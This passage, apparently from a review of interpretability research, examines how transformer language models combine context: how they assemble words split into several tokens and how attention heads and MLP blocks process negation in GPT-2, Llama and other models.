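However, the neurons don't show that the first layer handles negation, because a weighted sum mostly ignores word order. In "The film was not good but the food was", moving "not" to the end reverses both judgements, yet the total changes only through the position weights. The context that such a sum captures is closer to a topic or a style. It might help with a word like "haunting" in Hatua's domain condition, since the film's genre alone may be enough to adjust it.

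Gibson's analysis also suggests that first-layer heads partly divide the work. Heads 7 and 11, which have the highest scores for joining tokens in Kamoda and colleagues' study, aren't among Gibson's six broad heads. Head 6 also scores high for joining tokens, but it is one of the broad heads. Its affinities may rank likely neighbours correctly but be too weak to concentrate its attention on them.

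It is unclear how common context-sensitive neurons are. Gibson reports hundreds among the layer's 3,072 neurons, but chose the cut-off so that it would select at least 100.

### When information passes through a head

Both of these analyses rely on the simple inputs of the first layer. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, offer a description that applies at any depth. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of directions, one on each side of the matrix, each with a number for its strength:

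W_QK = Σ λ_n · q_n · k_nᵀ

W_OV = Σ ω_m · o_m · v_mᵀ

Suppose a head at "good" could attend to "not". The unscaled attention score is the sum, over all query-key pairs, of λ_n times the projection of "good" on q_n times the projection of "not" on k_n. The score rises when "good" matches q_n and "not" matches k_n for a pair with a large λ_n. The head's output then depends on the projections of "not" on the v directions, each multiplied by its strength ω_m. Information therefore passes from "not" to "good" when the two words match a strong query-key pair and "not" also matches a strong v direction.

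In an invented example, "good" has a projection of 2 on one q direction, "not" has a projection of 3 on the matching k direction, and λ is 4. GPT-2 small divides the product of these numbers, 24, by 8, the square root of its head size, to get a score of 3. Because attention grows exponentially with the score, "not" gets about 20 times as much attention as a token with a score of 0. If "not" also has a projection of 4 on a v direction with a strength of 0.5, the head writes a vector of length 2 multiplied by the share of attention "not" receives. If "not" had a projection of 0 on every v direction, the head could give it nearly all its attention and still write nothing from it.

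The query-key part of the condition isn't strictly necessary. A head whose scores are all equal still attends to every token and copies from each, which is roughly how Gibson's broad heads work. The formula also leaves out the rotation that Llama and many other recent models use to encode position, so it describes their attention only approximately.

Cho and colleagues studied ten models, including BERT and several from the Llama and Qwen families. To measure how much information a word carries on its own, they put 800 words into 150 questions and recorded how far each word moved the model's answers from the average. They then put every word into the same 128 sentence templates and compared the word's vectors across them. The vectors varied more for words that carried little information, which the researchers take to mean that these words absorb more context. The vectors varied less for rare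 words and words with specific meanings, such as famous names.

Vector length may be a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. If a word starts with a longer vector, adding the same contextual information changes its direction less, and Cho and colleagues measured only direction. In GPT-2, which Cho and colleagues didn't test, Kamoda and colleagues found that the embeddings of rarer tokens have higher variance and therefore tend to be longer. So the direction of "Newton" could vary less than that of "he" even if heads added equally long vectors to both.

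The weights provide separate evidence about where the information comes from. In Cho and colleagues' models, informative words had larger projections on heads' strongest k and v directions, which makes these words likely sources of the information. Kamoda and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the term that depends only on the earlier token made head 7 favour rare tokens. The term's correlation with token frequency was −0.68.

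General tendencies like these can't predict what happens to a particular pair of words. For example, Cho and colleagues found that nouns for people and animals changed the representation of "who" more than that of "which". For negation, the exceptions may matter most. A rule that rare words are the main sources of information would make "not" an unlikely source because it is very common, yet "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

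A single head can also have several unrelated functions, so assigning one function to each head would miss some of them. In Llama 3.2-1B, one pair of directions in a layer 11 head links "pumpkin" to "Halloween", while another pair responds to phrases about places of origin.

### Attention maps and the logit lens

Recording where heads attend is the oldest and simplest way to look for contextual integration. Researchers used to inspect these attention maps by eye, but Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, automated the search by training an image model on 72 million maps from StarCoder2, a family of models for computer code. A classifier using only the maps could predict whether StarCoder2's next output would be correct, with an accuracy of 55 to 70 per cent depending on the task. Katzy and colleagues suggest using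 the method to choose heads for closer study. Attention maps don't show what a head copied, and the same head may attend for different reasons in different texts, as the "pumpkin" head shows.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Researchers can use it to see at which layer a prediction forms.

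The lens is less suited to finding where a model recognises or modifies a word. At "good" in "The film was not good", it lists candidates for the next token, such as a full stop, and the negation may not affect the model's predictions until much later in the text. Early layers can also write information in directions that the unembedding hardly reads. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings share only some of their directions. The model may therefore have combined "not" and "good" in layer 3 even if the lens shows no trace of negation there.

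### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

A linear probe can read any direction in the residual stream, including those the lens misses, so it can also detect information the model doesn't use. Suppose a probe on layer 9 can tell perfectly whether "not" came before "good". An early head may have written that information many layers earlier, and a later component uses it only if its weights read the direction that carries it. If neither the later components nor the unembedding read that direction, changing the vector along it would leave the output unchanged, even though the probe is perfectly accurate.

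In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) found that attention maps have the same weakness. English uses "it" for most things, but German and French pronouns depend on the gender of the noun they refer to, which is often in an earlier sentence. Mąka and colleagues gave two translation models sets of translations that differed only in the pronoun and recorded how often each model preferred the correct one. They measured how much attention each head gave to the noun, then set that attention to 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

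In the larger model, several heads that process the English text attended from the pronoun to its noun when the model translated into French, but changing their attention had no effect on accuracy. Other heads gave the noun little attention but improved accuracy when Mąka and colleagues forced them to attend to it, in one case by about 3 percentage points. In the smaller model, one head attended to the noun, and reducing that attention lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, while increasing it raised accuracy by more than 5.

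The heads with no effect may serve some other purpose, as Mąka and colleagues suggest. They might also back each other up, as some heads in GPT-2 do. In either case, from their attention maps alone, they would have seemed to be where the model works out what "it" refers to.

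## Interventions on word recognition

Interventions on word recognition have mostly targeted words that are split into several tokens. Tokenisers split words by frequency rather than meaning, so the pieces often make no sense by themselves. Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 32 layers, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east". It receives "Hawaii" as two tokens but "hawaii" as four. Information flows only from left to right, so the model can combine all four pieces of "northeastern" only at "astern" or later.

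### Signs of an inner vocabulary

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for representations of whole words in Llama-2-7B. They collected 10,000 real words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier using the vector at the last token distinguished words from nonwords with 89 per cent accuracy at layer 13, up from near chance in the first layers. At the second-to-last token its accuracy was only 61 per cent, so it was probably detecting complete words and not just familiar token sequences.

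They then tested whether the vector encoded the particular word by taking words that have their own token, such as "cats", and feeding them to the model in pieces, as "ca" and "ts". By layer 15, the vector at the last piece was closest to the original word's embedding in more than 80 per cent of cases. When a spelling mistake caused the split, the figure was about 40 per cent.

Words that always take several tokens have no embedding to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector from the word's last token into a second prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the full word in 64 per cent of cases, though it had never received such vectors as input during training. For 23 per cent of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may have no stored representation of those words, or it may store them in a form that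 the second prompt can't use.

The study's strongest evidence comes from ablation. For each split word, Kaplan and colleagues found the MLP blocks whose output at the last piece already resembled the whole word, usually one or two of the 32, and set that output to zero. The share of words they could decode from the last piece fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing randomly chosen blocks had little effect. This test is partly circular, since the same decoding method both selected the blocks and measured the damage. A second test instead measured how often the model could name the capitals of countries whose names had been split in two. Its accuracy was 88 per cent with all blocks intact, 74 per cent with random blocks removed, and 41 per cent with the selected blocks removed.

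Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each position in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes would no longer recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the vector at "Wars". Accuracy did not drop this way at other positions, which suggests that the models replace the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

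The effect is clear on average but unreliable for individual words. Feucht and colleagues used it to extract a list of about 1,800 sequences that Llama-2-7B might treat as units. About 45 per cent of these sequences were multi-token words or names, but the list included only about 2 per cent of the multi-token words and names in the text. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the model may have moved it to directions the probe doesn't read.

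### Pairs that share a token

Neither study identifies the heads that bring the pieces together. The most exact localisation so far comes from Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, who also split words that have their own token. Each word then has a reference, namely the vector that the model computes when it receives the word whole. They call the match between the two versions canonicity:

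canonicity = cosine similarity (vector at the last piece, vector at the whole-word token)

They measured both vectors at layer 30 (counting from 0) of Llama-2-7B, the second-to-last layer. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Canonicity also correlates with the model's next-token predictions. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the most likely next token was the same as after the whole word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the lowest fifth. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts much the same continuations as after "advanced", such as "technology", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

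Busigin and Pinter then built more than 12,000 pairs, each with one split that the model assembles well and one that it assembles badly. In half of the pairs, the two splits share their last piece, as in "po" + "or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" (0.48). The position of "or" starts with the same embedding in both, so any difference that arises there must come from the first piece through attention. In the other half, the splits share their first piece, as in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Attention has the same first piece to copy from in both, so the difference must come from how the model processes the second piece.

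For each pair, they took one component's output at the last piece from the successful run and patched it into the failed run. They then measured how close the failed run came to the *other* word, so a successful patch makes the model represent "err" + "or" as "poor". The score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes, calculated like the recovery score for activation patching.

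Patching the attention output of layer 1 in word pairs with the same last piece raised average similarity to the other word from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful runs scored 0.91, so the patch closed 53 per cent of the gap (0.25 of 0.47).

### Attention first, then the MLP block

No other single component in any layer closed as much of the gap in these pairs. Patching components in layer 0 had no effect, so the first piece begins to influence the outcome at layer 1. In the pairs with the same first piece, patching layer 1 attention closed only 1 per cent of the gap, because the attention outputs were already nearly identical (mean cosine similarity 0.95), while patching the layer 1 MLP block closed 53 per cent. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings information about the first piece to the last position and that the MLP block combines it with the second piece.

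The evidence is stronger for attention than for the MLP block. In "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the MLP block receives different second pieces, so its output would differ even if it ignored "fo". Two other results make it unlikely that the block ignores "fo". The layer 0 MLP block also receives the second piece, but patching it did not produce a meaningful reconstruction. And in pairs with the same last piece, patching MLP outputs closed up to 28 per cent of the gap, at layer 2. Those outputs must contain information about the first piece, though the blocks may only be passing it on. Path patching would test this more directly by changing only what layer 1 attention sends to the layer 1 MLP block.

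The attention patch also changes the model's predictions. It raised the share of failed splits that led to the same top prediction as the other word, given whole, from 3.5 to 27.6 per cent. For successful splits, the share was 60.4 per cent. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 1 per cent of the gap between failed and successful splits.

As a control, Busigin and Pinter applied the same attention patch to ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". These pairs have no single-token version, so they scored both the pairs and the split words against the successful or source run's own vector. The patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 50.8 per cent for split words, so layer 1 attention matters much more for split words than for pairs of this kind. But changing "the" to "a" barely affects what "cat" means. A harder control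 would compare "not good" with "very good", to test whether layer 1 attention also helps combine words whose meanings interact.

### Whether the MLP block looks words up

Kaplan and colleagues, drawing on the idea that MLP blocks act as key-value memories, describe the second stage as retrieval from an inner lexicon stored in those blocks. Busigin and Pinter tested this by multiplying the layer 1 MLP block's output at the last piece by a factor from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal strength of 1, then declined. They found no threshold or step in this change, and conclude that the block does not retrieve words as discrete entries.

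The smooth curve is evidence against an all-or-nothing effect, but it doesn't rule out lookup inside the block, because the researchers scale the block's output after any lookup has already happened. If the block had retrieved a fixed vector for "poor", halving that vector could still produce a halfway result in later layers. A better test would scale the attention signal entering the block and check whether the block's output changes gradually or jumps.

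The disagreement is also smaller than it seems, because Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and that the model may retrieve it in more than one layer. The score of 0.78 at zero strength is consistent with this, since much of the information about the word remains without the layer 1 block. Removing the layer 0 MLP block did similar damage, while removing any block after layer 3 had almost no effect.

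### Three heads that depend on one another

Busigin and Pinter separately patched the outputs of the 32 heads in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B and traced most of the attention effect to three of them. Head 27 alone closed 17 per cent of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 per cent. Patching all three closed 39 per cent, which is 15 percentage points more than the sum of the separate effects.

This excess is a problem for any method that ranks heads one at a time. Heads 24 and 28 add 7 points when patched into the failed run by themselves, but 22 when patched in after head 27. Their effect depends on what else reaches the last position, so neither figure is their true importance. A researcher who kept only the heads with large individual effects might drop both, leaving a circuit that closes 17 per cent of the gap instead of 39.

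The excess probably arises in the MLP blocks, whose neurons may respond strongly only when several signals arrive together. Some of it may come from the measure itself, since cosine similarity doesn't increase in equal steps as one adds vectors.

Patching one head at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination. Testing every group of heads would find them, but a layer with 32 heads has 4,960 groups of three alone. Another test needs fewer runs: patch in the layer's whole attention output, then return one head at a time to its value from the failed run. This would also reveal those heads, but it would miss heads whose role other heads can fill. Researchers therefore need to test heads both ways before they rule any out.

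Almost all of the effect came from the heads' value vectors at the first piece. Patching the queries, keys or attention patterns did almost nothing. The heads therefore attend in much the same way in both runs but copy different information. This is partly because the input contains only a start marker and two pieces, so the heads have few places to attend. In a full sentence, a head would also have to find the right earlier pieces. The query-key scores that Kamoda and colleagues calculated for GPT-2 are relevant to that step.

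The three heads' outputs point only slightly towards the whole word's embedding, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. A search for heads whose output closely matches the embedding of "poor" would probably have missed them.

### Longer words

Words split into more pieces take more layers to recognize. Busigin and Pinter compared splits such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", which differ only in the first piece. They patched the whole residual vector at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed at least 80 per cent of the gap. This was layer 2 for two-piece words, layer 5 for three-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words.

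Some information about the first piece reaches the last piece through the middle pieces. Busigin and Pinter showed this by replacing the vectors at the middle pieces of a successful run with those from the failed run. The middle pieces are identical in both words, so any damage must come from changing what those positions had already gathered about the first piece. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each step along the word. Replacing all the middle vectors at layer 2 lowered canonicity at the last piece by 9 per cent for three-piece words and 21 per cent for five-piece words. Most of the information therefore either reaches the last piece directly or can still do so when the middle vectors are replaced.

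For five-piece words, the combined damage was 1.6 times the sum of the damage from each position. The three heads also had a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects, but that seems to be because they depend on each other. Here, the reason is that the relays can compensate for each other, like the backup heads in GPT-2.

### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter found the same order, attention and then MLP blocks, in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers involved differed greatly. For eight of the models, the table gives the layer by which patching the last piece closed at least 80 per cent of the gap.

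| Model | Position encoding | Total layers | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
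| OPT-6.7B | learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter report that models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend directly on the distance between tokens, assemble two-piece words within 1 to 5 layers. Models with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2, take 5 to 10 layers. BLOOM falls in between. It uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows.

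Position encoding was the only architectural difference that cleanly divided the models. GPT-J and GPT-Neo are useful to compare because they share training data and a tokeniser but differ in position encoding, although they also differ in size. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but haven't tested, that a head with access to relative position can pick out the previous token immediately, while GPT-2 must first work out distances from absolute positions. Kamoda and colleagues found from the weights of GPT-2 small that its first-layer heads already favour nearby tokens, which complicates this explanation. That preference may still be too imprecise to pick out the pieces of one word.

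The GPT-2 results also qualify the evidence from weights. In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the whole vector at the last piece after layer 1 closed only 2.3 per cent of the gap. The first-layer heads that Kamoda and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small may begin the process, but the first two layers evidently don't determine the outcome in the larger versions. Those layers may still contribute despite the low score, because later heads in the failed run can read its original first piece and override the patch. Busigin and Pinter didn't test GPT-2 small, so nobody has yet shown by intervention which of its 144 heads assemble words.

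### Limits of the paired design

The design works only for words that also exist as a single token. This excludes rare words, technical terms and many names, the words for which assembly matters most. Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test suggests that models assemble many of these words too, but it doesn't show that they use the same heads to do so.

Another limitation is that canonicity only compares the model's vectors with each other, so a split word would count as a failure even if the model represented its meaning correctly in some other way. The behavioural results reduce this concern, but even in the top fifth, more than 20 per cent of splits changed the model's top prediction.

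Most of the experiments used words without any surrounding text. To test whether the findings also hold in sentences, Busigin and Pinter trained a linear probe on isolated words to predict whether assembly would succeed, using only the best and worst fifths of the splits. They then applied it to new words inside Wikipedia sentences. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the probe ranked a successful split above a failed one 91 per cent of the time, close to its 94 per cent on isolated words. Its accuracy fell in deeper layers as context accumulated at the last piece. In this model, most of the assembly of a two-piece word seems to happen before most of its integration with the sentence.

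Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, split words in context further, giving models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families multiple-choice questions split into single characters. Gemma-2-9B lost only 4 to 8 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 31 to 36. When Yang and colleagues stopped the characters of each word from attending to one another, starting in the early layers, accuracy fell substantially. It fell much less when they started in later layers.

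Yang and colleagues also subtracted the direction that stands for the whole word from the vectors at its characters. This lowered accuracy when they started in early layers but not in late ones, which suggests that the models use the assembled word early and don't need it later. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were readable in those early layers, yet removing them there caused much of the drop in accuracy. Both experiments confirm the general timing on a practical task, but they don't identify the exact heads and neurons involved, which the researchers leave as an open question.

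### Heads that copy whole words

Once the last piece represents a whole word, later heads can move that representation to other positions. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models for heads that do this. They repeated a sequence of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word's second appearance, they patched in each head's output and measured the probability of "ax", the word's second piece, one step later. An ordinary induction head copies only the next token, "w", so a head that also promotes "ax" may be copying the whole word.

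Token-copying heads attend to the next piece, "w", while word-copying heads tend to attend to the end of the word, where the representation of the whole word should be. Ablating the top word-copying heads in Llama-2-7B lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on copying nonsense. Ablating the top token-copying heads did the reverse. With 32 of these token-copying heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences that it should have repeated word for word. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

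Patching between languages gives the best evidence that the word-copying heads carry meaning rather than spelling. In one experiment, the outputs of 80 of these heads were taken from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted into a prompt translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child".

These results describe a large group of heads better than they describe any one head. The top word-copying head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability of the second piece by only 0.0011, and the next head's effect was about ten times smaller. Ablating the heads as a group has clear consequences, but the individual effects are so small that their order may mean little.

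The follow-up *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) used the weights of word-copying and token-copying heads to separate meaning from spelling in Llama-2-7B. Transforming vectors with the word-copying heads' weights raised accuracy on analogies such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing" from 47 to 80 per cent. The token-copying heads' weights instead brought out relations between word forms, such as "coding − code + dance = dancing".

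### Assembling a word and detecting its polarity

None of these experiments locates the components that detect a word's polarity, meaning whether it is positive or negative. When Busigin and Pinter's patch turns "error" into "poor", it may transfer everything that the model associates with "poor", including its grammar, typical continuations and negative tone. Locating the components that detect polarity would require comparing two words that differ in polarity but that the model assembles equally well, using a measure that depends on sentiment. Ablating the word-copying heads impairs the model's ability to find antonyms, which probably requires some information about polarity, but it also impairs synonyms and translations, as one would expect if the heads only copy the word to the position where the model uses it.

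GPT-2 doesn't have to assemble single-token words such as "good", "bad" and "not", but it does have to assemble words that are split into several tokens. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of "unhappiness", split into "un", "h" and "appiness". A component that responded to "un" alone would also respond to "unharmed" if the tokeniser split off the "un" there too. To tell the two words apart, the model has to detect polarity at or after the last token, once information from the earlier tokens has arrived.

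## Interventions on negation

Negation tests contextual integration more strictly than split words do, because "not" has no fixed effect on what comes next. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) contrast negation with factual recall in *How Language Models Process Negation*. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" can each raise the score of "Italy" on their own, so the model only has to add their effects. But "not" should favour "dog" over "frog" in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and "frog" over "dog" in "An animal that is not a mammal is a". A fixed contribution from "not" can't produce both preferences, so some component has to respond to "not" and the negated word together.

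In Chinese, the tokeniser can put a negation and the word it negates into one token, as in 不高 ("not tall"), an example from *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026). The model can then recognise the negated meaning from that token alone, as it recognises "short". In English, "not" and "tall" are separate tokens, so attention has to combine their information. Three studies from 2026 intervened on models to find where this happens, one in GPT-2 small and two in models with roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters.

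### Heads in the middle layers of GPT-2

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, by Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), uses 12,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in negation. The pairs follow eight templates, on subjects such as capitals, jobs and abilities, and cover seven forms of negation, from "not" to "can't". For each pair, the researchers calculated a negation effect score (NES) for one target word t:

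NES = log P(t after the affirmative text) − log P(t after the negated text)

The researchers used one template, statements about abilities such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", with 938 pairs to find the heads and 402 to test them. They saved the attention output at the last token before the target in the affirmative run and inserted it at the same position in the negated run. The effects were largest in layers 4 and 5, especially for head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4. The researchers place the negation circuit in layers 4 to 6.

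Zeroing the top heads' outputs raised the score for all five forms of negation in the test set, while zeroing random heads had little effect. This is reasonable evidence that the selected heads affect GPT-2's predictions in negated statements about abilities. Their role there is much less clear, because the meaning of the score depends on the target word.

Al Mofael and colleagues count a negative score as correct and a positive score as a failure. This is right if the target fits the negated sentence, as "London" fits "The capital of France is not". But if the target is "Paris", it should be less likely after "is not" than after "is", so a positive score is correct. They don't specify which kind of target they used. By their convention, GPT-2 fails on every pair about capitals, with a mean score of 2.04. If the targets were the true capitals, the same results would mean that GPT-2 got every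 pair right and typically made the capital nearly eight times as likely in the affirmative sentence as in the negated one.

The patching results are puzzling whichever word is the target. Suppose the target has a log-probability of −3 after the affirmative text and −4 after the negated text, for a score of 1. A patch that makes the negated run behave more like the affirmative one should raise the −4 towards −3 and lower the score towards 0. The mean score for abilities was 0.96, but patching in the strongest heads' affirmative outputs raised it. The researchers call this "affirmative drift", although on average the patch moved the target's probability further from its affirmative value. Their description could still be right if most of the effect came from the minority of pairs with negative scores.

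Their "rescue" test has a similar problem. After zeroing the heads, they inserted the heads' outputs from the affirmative run, and the score moved even further from its starting value. They accept that this step doesn't restore normal behaviour but still treat it as evidence that the heads are sufficient. The result shows only that the model's prediction depends on these heads' outputs.

### The reversed effect on xNot360

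The researchers then tested the same heads on xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs. This time, zeroing eight heads lowered the mean score from 0.762 to 0.755, and the rescue step raised it to 0.764. The paper treats lower scores as better, so by this measure removing the supposed negation circuit slightly improved GPT-2's handling of negation.

Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that, in their own templates, the heads favour affirmative statements, so removing the heads helps the model handle negation. They suggest that on xNot360 the same heads respond to words such as "not", so removing them hurts performance. This explanation contradicts their scoring convention, under which removal hurt performance in the templates and improved it on xNot360. It would fit the results if positive scores counted as correct.

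The reversal may not need an explanation, since the change is less than 1 per cent of the score. The pairs may also have been unsuitable. The researchers describe them as natural affirmative and negated sentences, but *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (2023), which introduced xNot360, describes pairs built from templates. Only 180 of the 360 pairs contain a sentence and its negation, so the other 180 have no reversal of meaning for a negation circuit to detect.

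The choice of position also casts doubt on the main result. If the text before the target is "The bird can" in one run and "The bird cannot" in the other, the patched position holds the negation itself. A head's output there might differ just because the current token differs, which is word detection by the definitions used so far. To test integration, the researchers would need to patch a position after both "not" and the word it modifies.

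### Layers 4 to 6 or layers 8 to 11

Hatua found the largest effect of simple negation at layer 11 of the same model, and the largest total effect of context in layers 8 to 11. The two studies differ in nearly every choice of method that affects results like these.

| | *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* | Hatua |
|---|---|---|
| Peak for negation | layers 4 and 5 | layer 11 |
| What the patch replaces | attention outputs, by layer and by head | a layer's activations, exact site not given |
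| Position | last token before the target | not given for the contextual tests |
| Output measured | log-probability of one next token | sentiment probe on the final layer |
| Sentences | abilities, such as "cannot jump" | evaluations, such as "not nice" |

The difference in what the two studies patch could be enough to explain their conflicting results. If a head in layer 5 writes a negation signal to the last position, patching attention outputs there reveals the signal only at layer 5, while patching the residual stream also reveals it in every later layer. The same mechanism could then produce a peak at layer 5 in one study and a rise towards layer 11 in the other.

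If Hatua instead replaced only what each layer adds, including its MLP output, the two results could reflect different steps, with middle-layer heads moving the negation and late MLP blocks applying it. Al Mofael and colleagues didn't test MLP blocks, so they would have missed a late block that combined "not" with "nice".

The patched position also matters, because a patch at a later token would miss a head that copies "not" to an adjective in layer 2. The output measure probably matters less. These differences can explain the disagreement, but nobody can show that they do without knowing Hatua's patch site. Patching attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream on the same set of sentences would settle the question.

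### Right shift, wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues studied larger models with prompts of the form "X that is not Y is". They wrote 162 questions in four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of affirmative and negated prompts. In their example, the affirmative prompt is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", where "indeed" replaces "not" so that both prompts have the same length. They compared the scores of one answer that suits the affirmative prompt ("frog") and one that suits the negated prompt ("dog").

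They measured whether the right answer has the higher score (accuracy) and whether negation shifts the two scores in the right direction by any amount (which they call sensitivity). If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 in the affirmative prompt and by 1 in the negated one, the model is sensitive to "not" but still answers "frog".

| Model | Affirmative prompts correct (%) | Negated prompts correct (%) | Pairs that shift the right way (%) | Negated prompts correct after attention sinking (%) | Layer where sinking starts |
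|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |

Accuracy on the negated prompts was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, yet the logit difference shifted in the right direction for nearly every pair. The models therefore process "not", but the shift is often not enough to make the answer correct. Finding this required measuring both accuracy and logit differences.

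### Following "not" through Llama

Zhou and colleagues first examined the last token of the negated phrase, "amphibian" in the example. By layer 4, a linear classifier could tell negated prompts from affirmative ones almost perfectly from the vector at that token. The vectors in the two kinds of prompt differed along roughly the same direction, whichever phrase the prompt negated.

The classifier shows that information about "not" has reached "amphibian", but not that the model uses it there. The shared direction is consistent with the earlier inference from first-layer weights that a head attending to "not" marks every word the same way.

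Zhou and colleagues introduced a form of ablation called attention sinking to find the heads that carry the result to the end of the prompt. Heads with nothing useful to move tend to attend to the first token of a text, a start marker without meaning. Sinking a head forces it to attend only to that token and the current one, so it can't bring in information from other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last token already gives these two tokens 79.5 per cent of its attention on average, so sinking a head should disturb the model less than zeroing its output.

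Sinking all the heads in a few neighbouring layers at a time, only at the last token of the prompt, sharply reduced accuracy on the negated prompts when the window was centred near layer 14 of Llama. Path patching, which replaced the attention outputs at the last token with those from the affirmative run, also pointed to middle layers in both Llama and Mistral. Together, the results suggest that attention moves "not" to the negated phrase in early layers and moves the combined result to the last token in middle layers.

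### Late attention that favours the wrong answer

By contrast, sinking the heads near layer 17 raised accuracy. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads implement a shortcut, promoting words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of "not". When they sank every attention layer from 17 onward, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent.

The figure is somewhat optimistic because it is the best result from trying every starting layer on the same prompts. Almost a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention can't be the only problem. The intervention also acted on whole layers rather than single heads, so "shortcut heads" refers to a group in the middle to late layers whose members nobody has identified.

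Evidence from training supports the idea of a learned bias. Across OLMo-2 checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose again and levelled off, although the model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. A model that was guessing would have stayed near 50 per cent.

Other work suggests that naming a concept keeps it active even when the text rejects it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) tested instructions such as "do not mention X" and found that a few middle-layer heads made X more likely, while early layers made it less likely. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept was harder to recover from a model's internal vectors than one the text simply mentioned, but far easier to recover than one that was absent. Finding "amphibian" in a model's activations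 is therefore poor evidence that the model has ignored "not".

### Building "not Y" or suppressing Y

A model could answer correctly in two ways. Under the suppression hypothesis, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. This is plausible because Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small contains heads that lower the scores of words they attend to. Under the construction hypothesis, the model builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that directly raises the scores of suitable answers, such as mammals.

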